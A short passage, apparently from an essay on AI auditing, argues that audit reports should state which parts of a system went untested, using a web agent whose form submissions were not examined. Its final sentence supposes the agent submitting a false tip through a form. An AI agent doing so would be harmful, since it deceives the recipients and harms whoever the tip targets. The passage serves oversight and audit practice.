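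Auditors cannot list a risk that nobody has imagined, but they can report which parts of a system they did not examine. For a web agent, they might write that they tested purchases and logins on ten websites, but did not test form submissions or examine the developer's internal use of the agent. A reader could then see that the agent might submit a false tip through a form, even if the auditors had never thought of that risk.
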